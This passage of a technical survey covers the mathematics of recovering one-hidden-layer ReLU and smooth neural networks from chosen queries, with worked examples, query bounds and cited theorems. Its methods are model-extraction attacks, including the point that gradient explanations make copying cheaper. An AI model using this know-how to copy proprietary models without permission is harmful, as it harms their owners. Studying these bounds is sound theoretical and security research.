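whether the unit turns on or off. If aᵢ is positive, the slope rises and g is convex at the break, like the bottom of a valley. If aᵢ is negative, the slope falls and g is concave, like the top of a hill. In the example the slope of g goes from 0 to −3 and then to −2. It falls at t = 0, so unit 2 has outer weight −1, and it rises at t = 1, so unit 1 has outer weight +1. Three queries are enough for this test: one at the break and one on each side.

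The gradient to the right of one break is also the gradient to the left of the next, so k units require only k + 1 gradients, or (k + 1)(d + 1) queries, not counting the queries used in the search.

### The active side, and how to do without it

The learner has now recovered every crease, every outer weight, and every weight vector up to sign. It has not yet determined which side of its crease each unit is active on, because no measurement at a crease can show this.

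If the weight vectors are linearly independent, the learner can find the active sides from a single gradient. At (2, 0) the gradient is (−2, 3), and it must be a combination of the recovered vectors in which every unit that is off has coefficient zero. Solving

c₁(1, 2) + c₂(−3, 1) = (−2, 3)

gives c₁ = c₂ = 1, so both units are on at (2, 0). Unit 2 is therefore active where 3x₁ − x₂ is positive. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, find the sides of all units in a layer with a system of equations like this one. For k units it takes k + 1 queries and about k³ arithmetic steps. Jagielski and colleagues instead handle the units one at a time, by moving the input in a direction that affects only one unit and checking which way changes the output.

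Both methods fail when k is greater than d, because there are then more unknown coefficients than equations. Each coefficient must be 0, 1 or −1, and for typical weights only one set of values fits the function, but the obvious way to find it is to try all 2ᵏ combinations of sides. According to Canales-Martínez and colleagues, earlier attacks on deeper networks did this for most layers, which would have meant trying 2²⁵⁶ combinations for a layer of 256 units.

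*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) avoids the search with the identity σ(t) − σ(−t) = t. Its learner guesses which side of its hyperplane each unit is active on, adds up the guessed units, and corrects the sum with one linear term.

In the example, using the differences exactly as they came out gives

G(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − σ(−3x₁ + x₂),

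with the wrong side for unit 2. F and G have the same creases and bend by the same amount at each, so F − G has no creases at all and is linear everywhere. The learner can measure it with one more gradient, at any point away from the creases, and finds −3x₁ + x₂. Hence

F(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − σ(−3x₁ + x₂) − 3x₁ + x₂.

At (1, 1), for example, F is 2 − 2 = 0, and the right side is 2 − 0 − 3 + 1 = 0. The learner has an exact formula for F without knowing which side unit 2 is active on. This works because only a sum follows the hidden layer. In a deeper network, the next layer would apply its ReLUs to the output of the wrongly oriented unit, and a linear term at the end could not correct the error.

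The same procedure easily handles the function that defeated correlational learners,

|x₁| + |x₂| − (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/√2,

hidden in a random plane of a d-dimensional space. A random line crosses its four creases at four different places. The function has a different gradient in each of its eight cells, so the binary search works. The difference of gradients at any break is a vector in the hidden plane, and two such vectors from different creases determine the plane. Each crease belongs to two units here, but the learner can treat the pair as one ReLU plus a linear term, since |t| = 2σ(t) − t.

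Jagielski and colleagues observe that their attack is not a statistical query algorithm, because it uses the difference between two particular linear pieces, which cannot be obtained from aggregate statistics. Lower bounds for statistical query learners therefore do not apply to it.

### Linearly independent weights

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved a theorem based on this method in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. It applies to networks without biases whose weight vectors have length one and are linearly independent, so there can be at most d units. They acknowledge that the geometric idea resembles one that Baum used in 1991 for networks of threshold units, which output only zero or one.

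They mainly study a stronger kind of access, the gradient query, in which the learner chooses x and receives the gradient of F there. A company could provide this access when it explains its model's decisions. A common way to explain an image classifier's decision is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the output, and the simplest saliency map is the gradient. For a linear model F(x) = w·x, a single gradient query reveals all the weights.

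In a network without biases, every crease passes through the origin, so a line through the origin would cross them all at the same point. To avoid this, Milli and colleagues choose both u and v, which define the line, at random from the standard Gaussian.

The breaks are probably not far from t = 0. Unit i has its break at t = −(wᵢ·u)/(wᵢ·v), a ratio of two independent normal variables, so the break lies farther than ℓ from zero with probability at most 2/(πℓ). If the learner accepts a failure probability of δ, adding these bounds over the k units shows that an interval of length proportional to k/δ contains all the breaks, except with probability at most a chosen fraction of δ.

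The breaks are also probably not close together. If the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors is at most 1 − c in absolute value, the probability that their breaks lie within r of each other is at most

3^(4/3)·(r/c)^(2/3).

There are fewer than k² pairs, so with high probability every gap is larger than a constant times cδ^(3/2)/k³. The length of the interval divided by this gap is polynomial in k, 1/δ and 1/c. The search halves the interval at each step, so it takes O(log(k/δ)) steps if we treat c as a constant. If two weight vectors are nearly parallel, c is small and the search takes longer, but the number of steps grows only logarithmically in 1/c.

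Linear independence ensures that two points in different cells always have different gradients, so comparing gradients shows whether two points are in the same cell. The gradient in a cell is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units that are on, and different subsets of linearly independent vectors have different sums.

Finding the side on which each unit is active also requires the weight vectors to be linearly independent. For each recovered vector zᵢ, the true unit is a multiple of either σ(zᵢ·x) or σ(−zᵢ·x). The learner writes F as a linear combination of all 2k functions, with unknown coefficients, and queries k points in one cell and their k opposites −x. Without biases, moving from x to −x switches each function on or off, so the equations separate into two systems, each with k equations and k unknowns. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, there are points for which both systems have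 a unique solution.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds a network equal to F everywhere, after

O(k log(k/δ))

gradient queries and some value queries. If it fails, it reports this. With value queries alone, the learner must estimate each gradient from nearby values, and the number becomes

O(dk log(k/δ)).

The step between neighbouring points must be small enough that none of these estimates uses points on both sides of a crease. Milli and colleagues prove that such a step exists.

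Both upper bounds exceed the minimum number of queries by only a logarithmic factor. The network has dk inner weights and k outer weights. A gradient query returns d numbers, so at least about k gradient queries are needed to supply as many equations as unknowns. A value query returns one number, so at least about dk value queries are needed.

Milli and colleagues trained new networks to match the answers of a target network, with and without its gradients, instead of running this algorithm. For a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, the copy needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 value queries. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, a popular way to smooth saliency maps, made almost no difference. These experiments measured accuracy on test images, a much weaker standard than the equality in the theorem, but they also suggest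 that copying a model takes far fewer queries with gradients than with outputs alone.

### Any width, in general position

Linear independence is a severe restriction, since it excludes every network with more units than inputs. Daniely and Granot remove it. Their title refers to networks with two hidden layers, but they also prove that a learner can exactly recover a one-hidden-layer network of any width k from

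O(k log(1/δ) + kd)

value queries, if the network is in general position. The letter δ now measures how far the network is from certain coincidences, and it is no longer a failure probability. Apart from the queries, the computation takes O(d²k) steps.

The learner follows the procedure of the worked example, with the first coordinate axis as its line. It guesses the active sides and adds a linear term instead of solving for them, so this step doesn't need independence. Independence also kept the binary search from going wrong, but the general position condition is enough for that.

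The search also takes fewer queries than in the value-query version of Milli and colleagues' algorithm, which estimates a full gradient at every step and needs about d queries each time. Daniely and Granot compare only the formula of g at each step, which takes two queries, and measure full gradients only after they have found a break. With 784 inputs (the number of pixels in a small image of a digit), 128 units and δ equal to one millionth, the search takes about 42 steps per unit. At two queries per step, the searches use about 11,000 queries and the gradients about 100,000 more. If each step required a full gradient, the searches alone would use more than four million.

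A network is δ-regular, in Daniely and Granot's terms, if it meets several conditions. Those for one hidden layer amount to the following:

- On each coordinate axis, every break lies at a distance between δ and 1/δ from the origin, and every piece is at least δ long.
- No two pieces on an axis have the same formula.
- No break lies within δ² of any point at which the binary search might measure a slope.
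- Around every break on an axis there is a ball of radius δ that meets no other crease.
- No two units share a crease, and no crease is nearly parallel to another crease or to an axis.

Most of these conditions guarantee that a particular measurement works. For example, the ball around a break leaves room to measure a gradient on each side. Others are for convenience. The worked example violates the first condition, because the crease of unit 2 passes through the origin, but the method still succeeded because the interval's midpoints happened to avoid that break. Daniely and Granot acknowledge that the conditions overlap and that randomising the queries might remove some of them.

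The learner of Chen and colleagues needs no such condition, but it finds only a network with small average error under Gaussian inputs. Daniely and Granot point out that an exact copy shows how many hidden units the original network has, while an approximation may have a quite different width.

### When only positive inputs are allowed

Daniely and Granot also consider a learner that may query only inputs with nonnegative coordinates and whose network has to be correct only on those inputs. A learner faces these conditions at the second hidden layer of a deeper network, since the ReLUs before it never output a negative number.

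The learner can now search only the positive half of each axis. It has to search all d axes because a crease may miss the positive half of the first. This search is enough to find every crease that matters. The crease w·x = b meets axis j at the point b/wⱼ. If b is not zero and none of these points is positive, every nonzero wⱼ has the opposite sign to b. Then w·x cannot equal b when all coordinates of x are nonnegative, so the crease lies outside the permitted region. The unit is linear on that region, and the final linear term accounts for it.

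In the worked example, the crease x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 meets the positive half-axes at (1, 0) and (0, ½), so the learner finds unit 1 twice, with the difference (1, 2) each time, and has to merge the copies. The crease 3x₁ = x₂, which has b = 0, runs from the origin into the permitted region and meets the half-axes only at the origin. A search of the half-axes would miss it, which is why b must not be zero. The requirement that breaks stay at least δ from the origin rules out such creases.

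The theorem gives a count of O(dk log(1/δ) + dk) queries. The proof sketch implies a larger count, with d²k in place of dk, because the learner measures gradients again each time it finds the same unit. The learner can avoid this by calculating where each known crease meets the other axes and measuring new gradients only at breaks that don't lie on a known crease.

### Why tiny perturbations are enough

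How restrictive is general position? Networks that are not δ-regular for any positive δ form a set of measure zero, so random weights from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one. This alone does not guarantee a fast algorithm, because δ could be extremely small. Daniely and Granot therefore prove a quantitative version. Take any one-hidden-layer network whose weights are at most M in absolute value, and add to each weight an independent random number between −2^(−d) and 2^(−d). With probability at least 1 − 2^(−d), the new network is δ-regular with

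δ = 2^(−2d)/(10(M + 1)²k²d^(3/2)).

To see where this comes from, consider the breaks of two units on one axis. The break of a unit is its bias divided by one of its weights. Fix everything except the random change to the bias of one unit. For its break to land within δ of the other, the bias must fall in an interval of length at most 2δ(M + 1). The random change spreads the bias evenly over an interval of length 2·2^(−d), so the probability is at most

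2δ(M + 1)/(2·2^(−d)) = 2^d·δ(M + 1).

The other near-coincidences have similar bounds, and the number to avoid is only polynomial in d and k. The probability that any of them occurs is less than 10(M + 1)²k²d^(3/2)·2^d·δ. With the value of δ above, this bound equals 2^(−d).

Such a δ is exponentially small, but the number of queries depends only on log(1/δ), which is about 2d plus terms logarithmic in k, d and M. The total is therefore O(kd + k log(kM)), usually no more than a constant times the number of weights. The learner cannot perturb the unknown network, so the result means that networks on which the method fails are rare, even very close to a badly behaved one.

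Daniely and Granot argue that trained networks are very likely to be in general position because training starts from random weights. The argument is plausible but is not a proof. They also warn that processing a network after training can undo general position. For example, pruning sets many weights to zero, and a unit with zero weight on an input has a crease parallel to that input's axis.

Precision is a more serious limitation. The guarantee for perturbed networks relies on measuring slopes at a scale of δ², or roughly 2^(−4d). For 784 inputs, that requires more than 900 decimal places, while 64-bit arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits. A network with well-separated creases has a much larger δ and needs far less precision. But if the original network contains a narrow ridge with the same formula on both sides, a perturbation of size 2^(−d) makes the two formulas differ by only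 about that much. With exact answers, the binary search detects the difference and finds the ridge, but rounding would hide it. Daniely and Granot describe their work as mostly theoretical for this reason, and leave open the case where queries and answers have limited precision.

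## What if hidden units nearly coincide or cancel?

Binary search can miss a break when two linear pieces of the network have the same formula, so the theorems in the previous section exclude such networks. The polynomial-time algorithm of Chen and colleagues does not need this restriction, so it also works for networks whose units almost coincide or almost cancel. But it makes many more queries and achieves only a small average error.

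### A bump that binary search misses

A network with one input and three units shows the difficulty:

F(x) = σ(x − a) + σ(x − a − δ) − σ(2x − 2a − δ).

| Range of x | Units that are on | F(x) |
|---|---|---|
| below a | none | 0 |
| a to a + δ/2 | first | x − a |
| a + δ/2 to a + δ | first and third | a + δ − x |
| above a + δ | all three | 0 |

The graph of F is a triangular bump of width δ and height δ/2. F is zero everywhere else, because the slopes 1, 1 and −2 add up to zero once all three units are active.

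Let a = 1 and δ = 0.01, and suppose the learner searches the interval from −3 to 3. The formula is 0 at both the left end and the midpoint, so the search discards the left half. The formula is also 0 at the next midpoint, 1.5, so the search discards the part from 0 to 1.5, which contains the bump. The formula is 0 at every later midpoint too, and the search reports no breaks. The faster search of Jagielski and colleagues has the same problem because it also starts from the formulas at the ends of a long interval.

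Such repeated formulas are easy to produce in networks with more units than inputs (k > d), because the weight vectors are then linearly dependent and two different sets of active units can give F the same gradient. Chen and colleagues point out that such a network can have many pieces with the same slope on any given line.

### What it costs to find the bump

If the interval from −3 to 3 is divided into 600 pieces of length 0.01 and the bump fills one of them, a query gives a nonzero answer only if it falls inside that piece. Each zero answer rules out at most one piece, so in the worst case the learner needs 600 queries to check them all. A grid of 600 evenly spaced points is also enough, because the spacing is 6/601, slightly less than the width of the bump. If the position of the bump is random, any learner, even one that chooses its queries at random, needs 300 queries for an even chance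 of finding it.

A bump this small may not matter, though. Its mean square under Gaussian inputs is approximately

φ(a)·δ³/12,

where φ is the Gaussian density. For a = 1 and δ = 0.01 this is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the tolerance ε is one millionth, the learner can output the zero function and succeed. The search becomes necessary only when ε is small enough for the bump to count.

This gives a lower bound in terms of ε. Consider bumps between −1 and 1, where the density is at least 0.24 and the mean square of a bump is therefore at least 0.02δ³. If all answers are zero, the learner outputs the same F′ whether the network is zero or has a bump in an unchecked place. F′ can't be within the tolerance of both functions if the mean square of the bump exceeds 4ε. We can ensure this by making δ slightly larger than (200ε)^(1/3). There is then room for about

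2/δ ≈ 0.34/ε^(1/3)

separate positions, and a learner that must always succeed has to check essentially all of them. For ε = 10⁻⁹ there are about 340 positions, and for ε = 10⁻¹² about 3,400. In some related problems, such as finding a single threshold on a line, the freedom to choose inputs reduces the cost from about 1/ε to log(1/ε). Chen and colleagues conclude from the bump that no such saving is possible here and that the cost must grow like some power of 1/ε.

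The bump also shows why the theorem needs bounds on the weights. Bounding the mean square of F would not be enough. If we multiply the bump by δ^(−3/2), its mean square is about φ(a)/12, however small δ is, but finding it still takes about 1/δ queries. So no bound on the number of queries can depend only on d, k, ε and the mean square of F. A bound on the weights excludes very narrow bumps scaled this way, because their weights are so large. When δ is one millionth, they are a billion or more.

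Queries are no better than random examples for finding the bump. A Gaussian input lands in the bump at a = 1 with probability about 0.24%, so finding it takes about 400 random examples on average. Queries help afterwards, because the learner can measure F around the point it found. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026), in *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries*, describe this for a single ReLU with d inputs that is on for a fraction p of Gaussian inputs. The learner can work out the unit's weights only from examples on which the unit is on, and it needs about d of them. This takes about d/p labels with random examples, whereas a learner with queries needs about 1/p labels to find one such point and about d more near it. For d = 1,000 and p = 0.01, the totals are roughly 100,000 labels with random examples and 1,100 with queries.

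If the answers are exact, a learner can skip the search for a single ReLU by querying very far from the origin, where the unit is on in about half of all directions. This fails if the answers fit a ReLU only on average over Gaussian inputs, since distant answers can then be arbitrary. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that about 1/p queries are essentially unavoidable in that case. Querying far away also fails for the bump, which has no effect on distant answers.

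### The theorem and the algorithm

As before, we can scale each unit so that its outer weight aᵢ is +1 or −1. Suppose every weight vector has length at most R and every bias has absolute value at most B. For any tolerance ε and failure probability η, the randomised algorithm of Chen and colleagues outputs, with probability at least 1 − η, a one-hidden-layer network F′ whose mean squared error under Gaussian inputs is at most ε. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, k, R, B, 1/ε and log(1/η). The guarantee holds for any angles between the weight vectors and any network width. According to Chen and colleagues, this was the first guarantee in any learning model for general one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with biases.

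The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a random line u + tv, where u is a Gaussian vector and v is a random vector of length one. Divide the segment from t = −τ to t = τ into intervals of equal length r.
2. At the midpoint of each interval, measure the formula of F, meaning its gradient and constant term.
3. For every ordered pair of intervals, subtract one formula from the other. If the difference is w·x − b, add σ(w·x − b) to a list of candidate units, unless w or b exceeds a limit set in advance.
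4. Query F at random Gaussian inputs, and use linear regression to find the best-fitting combination of the candidate units and a linear function.

The output is the fitted combination, which is itself a one-hidden-layer network.

Take the bump with a = 1 and δ = 0.01, and let r = 0.002. On the interval from −3 to 3 there are 3,000 midpoints, five of which lie in the bump. Two are on the rising side, where the formula is x − 1, and two are on the falling side, where it is 1.01 − x. The fifth is exactly at the peak, so its measurement is useless. The differences between the formulas include

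- (x − 1) − 0 = x − 1;
- (x − 1) − (1.01 − x) = 2x − 2.01;
- 0 − (1.01 − x) = x − 1.01.

These are the inputs to the three units. Regression can give them the coefficients 1, −1 and 1, and give zero to the candidates from the useless measurement. With r = 0.05, the nearest midpoints would be 0.975 and 1.025, so the learner would miss the bump and output zero, with an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

To measure a gradient, the learner takes a step from the midpoint in each of d random directions, short enough to stay in the same cell, and solves d linear equations. If the interval contains no break, its midpoint is at least r/2 from the nearest break along the line. A crease almost parallel to the line can be much closer to the midpoint, but this is unlikely when the line's direction is random. With high probability, a step of about ηr/(4k√d) is short enough at every such midpoint.

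The values of r and τ and the length of this step depend only on the parameters in the theorem, so a learner that knows those parameters can choose all its queries before seeing any answers. A list of queries fixed in advance can be enough for small average error, though no such list is enough for exact recovery.

### Why close breaks come from similar units

However small r is, some networks have several breaks within a single interval. The proof shows that this does little harm, because breaks close together on a random line almost always come from nearly identical units.

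Chen and colleagues call two units (w, b) and (w′, b′) (Δ, α)-close if

|sin θ| ≤ Δ and ‖bw′ − b′w‖ ≤ α‖w‖‖w′‖,

where θ is the angle between w and w′. The first condition means that the creases are almost parallel. The second means that they are also in almost the same place. When w and w′ point in the same direction, it says that b/‖w‖ and b′/‖w′‖, the signed distances of the creases from the origin, differ by at most α. Close units can have weight vectors of very different lengths, and they can be active on opposite sides of their creases. The three units of the bump are (0, δ)-close, since their creases are parallel and at most δ apart.

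These conditions come from the distance between two breaks on the line. Unit i has its break at tᵢ = (bᵢ − wᵢ·u)/(wᵢ·v). Subtracting two such fractions gives

|tⱼ − tᵢ| ≥ |z·v|, with z = [(wᵢ·u)wⱼ − (wⱼ·u)wᵢ + bⱼwᵢ − bᵢwⱼ]/(‖wᵢ‖‖wⱼ‖).

The part of z that contains u is random, with typical length about |sin θ|. The rest is fixed, and its length is the quantity in the second condition. If the angle is not small, the random part is unlikely to make z very short. If the angle is small but the fixed part is long, it dominates and z is again not very short. Finally, a random v is unlikely to be almost perpendicular to z.

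Let α be a suitable constant times Δ√log(k/η). Then, with probability at least 1 − η, the breaks of any two units that are not (Δ, α)-close are separated by at least a constant times

Δη²/(k⁴(√d + √log(k/η))).

The algorithm uses this expression, with a suitable constant, as the interval length r.

A run of breaks is a cluster if each is less than 2r from the next. The first and last breaks of a cluster can be up to about 2kr apart, so the proof applies the same result with kΔ in place of Δ. All units in a cluster are therefore close to each other, but the bound on their distance is k times larger. Neighboring clusters are at least 2r apart, so the gap between them contains a whole interval. The midpoint of that interval gives a correct formula.

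What does the learner find when it subtracts the formula before a cluster from the formula after it? If the cluster is a single unit, the difference is aᵢ(wᵢ·x − bᵢ) or its negative, as in the previous section. For a larger cluster, the learner obtains a sum,

w\*·x − b\*,

in which each unit that turns on contributes aᵢ(wᵢ·x − bᵢ) and each unit that turns off contributes the negative of this. The learner doesn't know where the clusters begin and end, so it tries all pairs of intervals.

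### Replacing a cluster with two units

Two examples with one input show how this sum can stand in for a whole cluster. First take

σ(x − 1) + σ(x − 1.002).

The formula is 0 to the left of the cluster and 2x − 2.002 to the right. If no midpoint falls between the two breaks, the learner finds only the difference between these formulas, 2x − 2.002. The unit σ(2x − 2.002) has its break at 1.001, between the two original breaks, and differs from the sum of the original units by at most 0.001.

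In the second example the units face opposite ways:

σ(x − 1) + σ(1.002 − x).

The formula is 1.002 − x on the left and x − 1 on the right, and the difference is again 2x − 2.002. One unit is no longer enough, because the function rises on both sides. The learner needs a unit facing each way, and it has both because it subtracts each pair of formulas in both orders. The combination

½σ(2x − 2.002) + ½σ(2.002 − 2x)

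is within 0.002 of the original everywhere.

The general proof sorts the units of a cluster by the way they face. Suppose first that all of them are close to some unit (w\*, b\*). For the units facing the same way as w\*, write

wᵢ = γᵢw\* + a short vector perpendicular to w\*,

and replace σ(wᵢ·x − bᵢ) by γᵢσ(w\*·x − b\*). This turns the crease by a small angle and shifts it by a small distance. The turn does little harm, because the old and new units are on together or off together except in a thin wedge between their creases, and a ReLU has no jump there. The shift does little harm either, since changing the bias of a ReLU by some amount changes its output by at most that amount. After the replacement all these units are multiples of the same function, so they add up to one unit with coefficient

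Σ aᵢγᵢ.

The units facing the other way add up to a second unit in the same manner. The mean squared error of the whole replacement is at most a constant times

k²(Δ^(2/5) + α²)‖w\*‖².

The number of units in the cluster affects this error only through the factor k². Two units are enough to replace even a cluster of 500 nearly identical units.

### Clusters that nearly cancel

The replacement works only if the sum (w\*, b\*) that the learner measures is itself close to the units in the cluster. This can fail when the units almost cancel. Consider

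σ(x − 1) − σ(0.999x − 1.000998),

whose breaks are at 1 and 1.002. To the right of both, the formula is 0.001x + 0.000998. If the learner turns this difference into a candidate unit, the candidate has its crease at x = −0.998, far from either break. Once most of the slope has canceled, small differences between the biases are enough to move the crease a long way.

A linear function closely approximates any cluster that cancels this strongly. The function above is never larger than 0.004 on the interval from −3 to 3, so zero is a good replacement for it. Some clusters need a nonzero linear function, because units that face opposite ways can add up to one. In the extreme case, σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, two units share a crease but the slope does not change there.

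The proof compares F on the two sides of the cluster, which together contain every input outside the thin regions between the creases. On one side, all the units facing one way are on and the others are off, and on the other side it is the reverse. F follows one linear formula on each side, and the two formulas differ by exactly w\*·x − b\*. If w\* is short, b\* must be small too, because the creases almost coincide, so either formula is a good approximation on both sides. The thin regions add little error, since Gaussian inputs rarely fall in them and the slope of F is bounded.

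Chen and colleagues draw the line at

‖w\*‖ = (ΔR)^(2/9).

If w\* is longer, two units built from w\* and b\* approximate the cluster well, and if it is shorter, a linear function does. The bump is an example of the second case, with w\* and b\* both zero. When r is too large for the bump to be detected, zero is the right linear function, and the proof guarantees that the loss is small.

### Fitting the candidates

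A few units may have breaks beyond the ends of the segment. With high probability, these units all have very short weight vectors, so the learner can replace them with constants. Replacing σ(w·x − b) with σ(−b) changes a unit's output by at most |w·x|, so the mean squared error from replacing one unit is at most ‖w‖².

The proof has now accounted for every unit, so some combination of the candidates and a linear function is close to F. The learner hasn't identified which candidates are useful. Many come from unrelated pairs of intervals, and others from midpoints too close to a break. Regression makes it unnecessary to sort them. The problem is again convex, and its solution fits the sample at least as well as the combination in the proof. Because the coefficients and candidates are bounded, a polynomial number of examples is enough to make the error on new inputs small too.

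This last step uses only random Gaussian inputs, so the learner uses chosen queries only to produce the list of candidates.

### What remains hidden

Since the theorem allows arbitrarily narrow bumps, no learner with a bounded number of queries can always recover F exactly. Finding the weights approximately is also impossible in general, because networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same function.

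Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation*, collect several examples. One compares the networks

σ(x₁) + σ(x₁) and 2σ(x₁) + (1/n)σ(x₂).

For large n the outputs are almost equal on any bounded region, and the slopes differ by at most 1/n. In the first network both units depend on x₁. In the second, one unit must depend on x₂. However we rescale or reorder the second network, at least one of its weights differs from the corresponding weight of the first by 1 or more. In another example,

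nσ(nx₁) − nσ(nx₁ − x₂/n²),

the output is at most 1/n in absolute value when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Yet Berner and colleagues show that the weights of any two-unit network for this function must grow without limit as n grows. A learner that sees a function close to zero therefore can't conclude that the weights are small.

Liu's *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (2025) studies sums of more general functions, each of which depends on a single direction. To recover the individual directions, a learner needs a minimum angle between them, because terms with nearly identical directions can cancel. Liu notes that this condition may not be necessary for recovering the function. For ReLU networks and average error over Gaussian inputs, the theorem of Chen and colleagues shows that the function can be recovered without it.

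### Exact answers and binary search

Daniely and Granot show that random perturbations of size 2^(−d) almost always make binary search work, which seems to conflict with the lower bound for the bump. How can such a tiny change make the bump easy to find?

Suppose the bump lies along one coordinate of a network with 100 inputs. A perturbation of 2^(−100) is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. After it, the slopes of the three units no longer cancel exactly. To the left of the bump F is still zero, but to the right it has a slope of roughly 10⁻³⁰. The binary search now gets a different formula at 1.5 from the one at 0, so it keeps the part between them. Its next midpoints are

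0.75, 1.125, 0.9375, 1.03125, 0.984375 and 1.0078125.

At each of the first five points, the formula shows whether the bump lies to the left or right. The last point is inside the bump. Including the two earlier midpoints, 0 and 1.5, the search finds the bump with eight midpoints, while a grid may need 600 points.

All the information that guides this search is in digits beyond about the thirtieth decimal place. If the interface rounds its answers to 20 places, every input in this range that lies outside the bump gives zero, as it did in the original network. The argument about 600 positions then applies to every learner that stays in this range. So the perturbation makes the bump easy to find only because the answers are exponentially precise.

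Chen and colleagues also assume exact answers, but their algorithm does not depend on such tiny differences. It finds a bump by querying inside the bump, where the slope is 1 or −1. Its smallest steps are only polynomially small, which suggests a number of digits logarithmic in the parameters would be enough, although they do not prove this.

Liu proves a result of this kind for a different algorithm. Each answer may be wrong by up to 1/N, where N is polynomial in the parameters, and the learner still approximates the function everywhere in a ball of fixed radius. The theorem covers ReLU networks whose distinct directions are at least a minimum angle apart. Parallel units count as a single function of their shared direction, so this condition allows the bump.

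### How large is the polynomial?

The theorem does not state the degree of the polynomial, but the settings in the proof show that it is high. The bound on the squared error from a nearly linear cluster contains the factor Δ^(2/9). To bring this error below ε, the learner must make Δ about as small as ε^(9/2), and the interval length r is proportional to Δ. The segment must also be longer when ε is smaller, by a factor of about 1/√ε, so that only units with very short weight vectors have breaks outside it. Altogether, the number of intervals grows like

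1/ε⁵.

For ε = 0.01 this factor alone is ten billion, and each interval needs more than d queries. The query count grows even faster with the width k, because the same error bound contains a factor of k⁵, which becomes k^(45/2) when the learner solves for Δ.

The proof needs such short intervals partly because its estimates are rough. For the bump, the general lemma bounds the squared error by a polynomial times √δ, but the error is actually proportional to δ³. Better estimates would allow much longer intervals.

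The list of candidates is also longer than necessary. The number of pairs of intervals grows like 1/ε¹⁰, but most pairs give the same few differences. A line with k breaks has at most k + 1 pieces, so the intervals without breaks produce at most k + 1 different formulas. At most k intervals contain a break, and each adds at most one more formula. Removing duplicates would leave at most 2k(2k + 1) candidates to fit.

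Because r is proportional to η², setting the failure probability η to one millionth would make the intervals extremely short. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm several times with a moderate η, such as 1/4, and keep the network with the smallest error on fresh examples. The number of runs then grows only logarithmically in the inverse of the overall failure probability, as stated in the theorem.

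The bump shows that some networks require about 1/ε^(1/3) queries, while the analysis of the algorithm gives an upper bound of 1/ε⁵. The theorem does not determine where the true number lies between these bounds.

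## Do queries still work when the activation is not a ReLU?

The query algorithms for ReLU networks all depend on creases. A network with a smooth activation, such as the sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), has none. Its gradient changes gradually from point to point, so the difference between two gradients no longer belongs to a single unit. But each unit still varies in only one direction. We can write unit i as σᵢ(vᵢ·x), where vᵢ has length one and the function σᵢ absorbs the activation, the bias, the outer weight and the length of the weight vector. The network becomes

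F(x) = σ₁(v₁·x) + … + σₖ(vₖ·x).

Each term is a ridge function, which varies along only one direction, and σᵢ is its response. In the general problem, the learner knows neither the directions nor the responses, and the responses may all be different. Units with parallel weight vectors merge into one ridge function, so k is now the number of distinct directions.

### Curvature instead of creases

A smooth network has curvature, and the curvature also reveals the directions. Take

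F(x₁, x₂) = sin(2x₁) + sin(3x₁ + 4x₂).

The directions are v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with responses sin(2s) and sin(5s). The second derivatives of F at a point x form a matrix, the Hessian:

−4 sin(2x₁)·v₁v₁ᵀ − 25 sin(3x₁ + 4x₂)·v₂v₂ᵀ.

Only the coefficients of v₁v₁ᵀ and v₂v₂ᵀ change with x, so a learner that measures the Hessian at several points finds the set of all linear combinations of these two matrices. The only rank-one combinations are multiples of v₁v₁ᵀ or v₂v₂ᵀ, and each gives the direction of v₁ or v₂ up to sign.

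*Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples* (Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies, 2018) turned this idea into an algorithm for unknown responses. The algorithm first measures gradients, which are combinations of the vᵢ, to find the k-dimensional space that contains all the directions. It then needs Hessians only within that space. With 100 inputs and 10 directions, a gradient takes 101 queries and a Hessian takes 66. The resulting approximation is accurate at every point of the unit ball, which is a stronger guarantee than a small average error.

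However, the theorem requires the directions to be linearly independent, so there can be at most d of them. The responses must have three continuous derivatives, which excludes the ReLU. The gradients and Hessians must also vary enough to reveal every direction, and the query answers must be exact.

Hessians can be used to identify more than d directions, but not arbitrarily many. If we add a third ridge function to the example, in the direction (0, 1), every symmetric 2-by-2 matrix becomes a combination of the three matrices vᵢvᵢᵀ, so the learner can infer nothing about the directions from the set of combinations. In d dimensions this happens at about d²/2 directions. In *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*, Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022) reach this limit up to logarithmic factors. They assume random directions, small biases and a single smooth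 activation that the learner knows. Their algorithm needs about dk² queries, again up to logarithmic factors. When k is much larger than d, they do not prove that it runs in polynomial time, because the search for rank-one matrices can stop at a local maximum that corresponds to no unit. In their experiments, the search still worked with little computation almost up to the limit.

Errors in the answers are a further problem. A learner can estimate a second derivative from

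(F(x + s) − 2F(x) + F(x − s))/s²,

where s is a small step. If each answer is wrong by up to ν, the estimate can be wrong by 4ν/s². A step of 0.001 multiplies the errors by four million. In the 2018 paper, Fornasier and colleagues acknowledge that their result would need significant changes if the answers to chosen queries were noisy.

### A theorem for unknown responses

Liu proves a theorem that allows any number of directions, responses that need not be smooth, and slightly wrong answers. It makes these assumptions:

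- Each response satisfies σᵢ(0) = 0. This costs nothing, since the learner can query F(0) and subtract it.
- Each response is L-Lipschitz, which means that its slope never exceeds L in absolute value.
- The lines through any two directions meet at an angle of at least θ.
- Every answer is within ν of F(x). The errors can otherwise be arbitrary, even chosen by an opponent.

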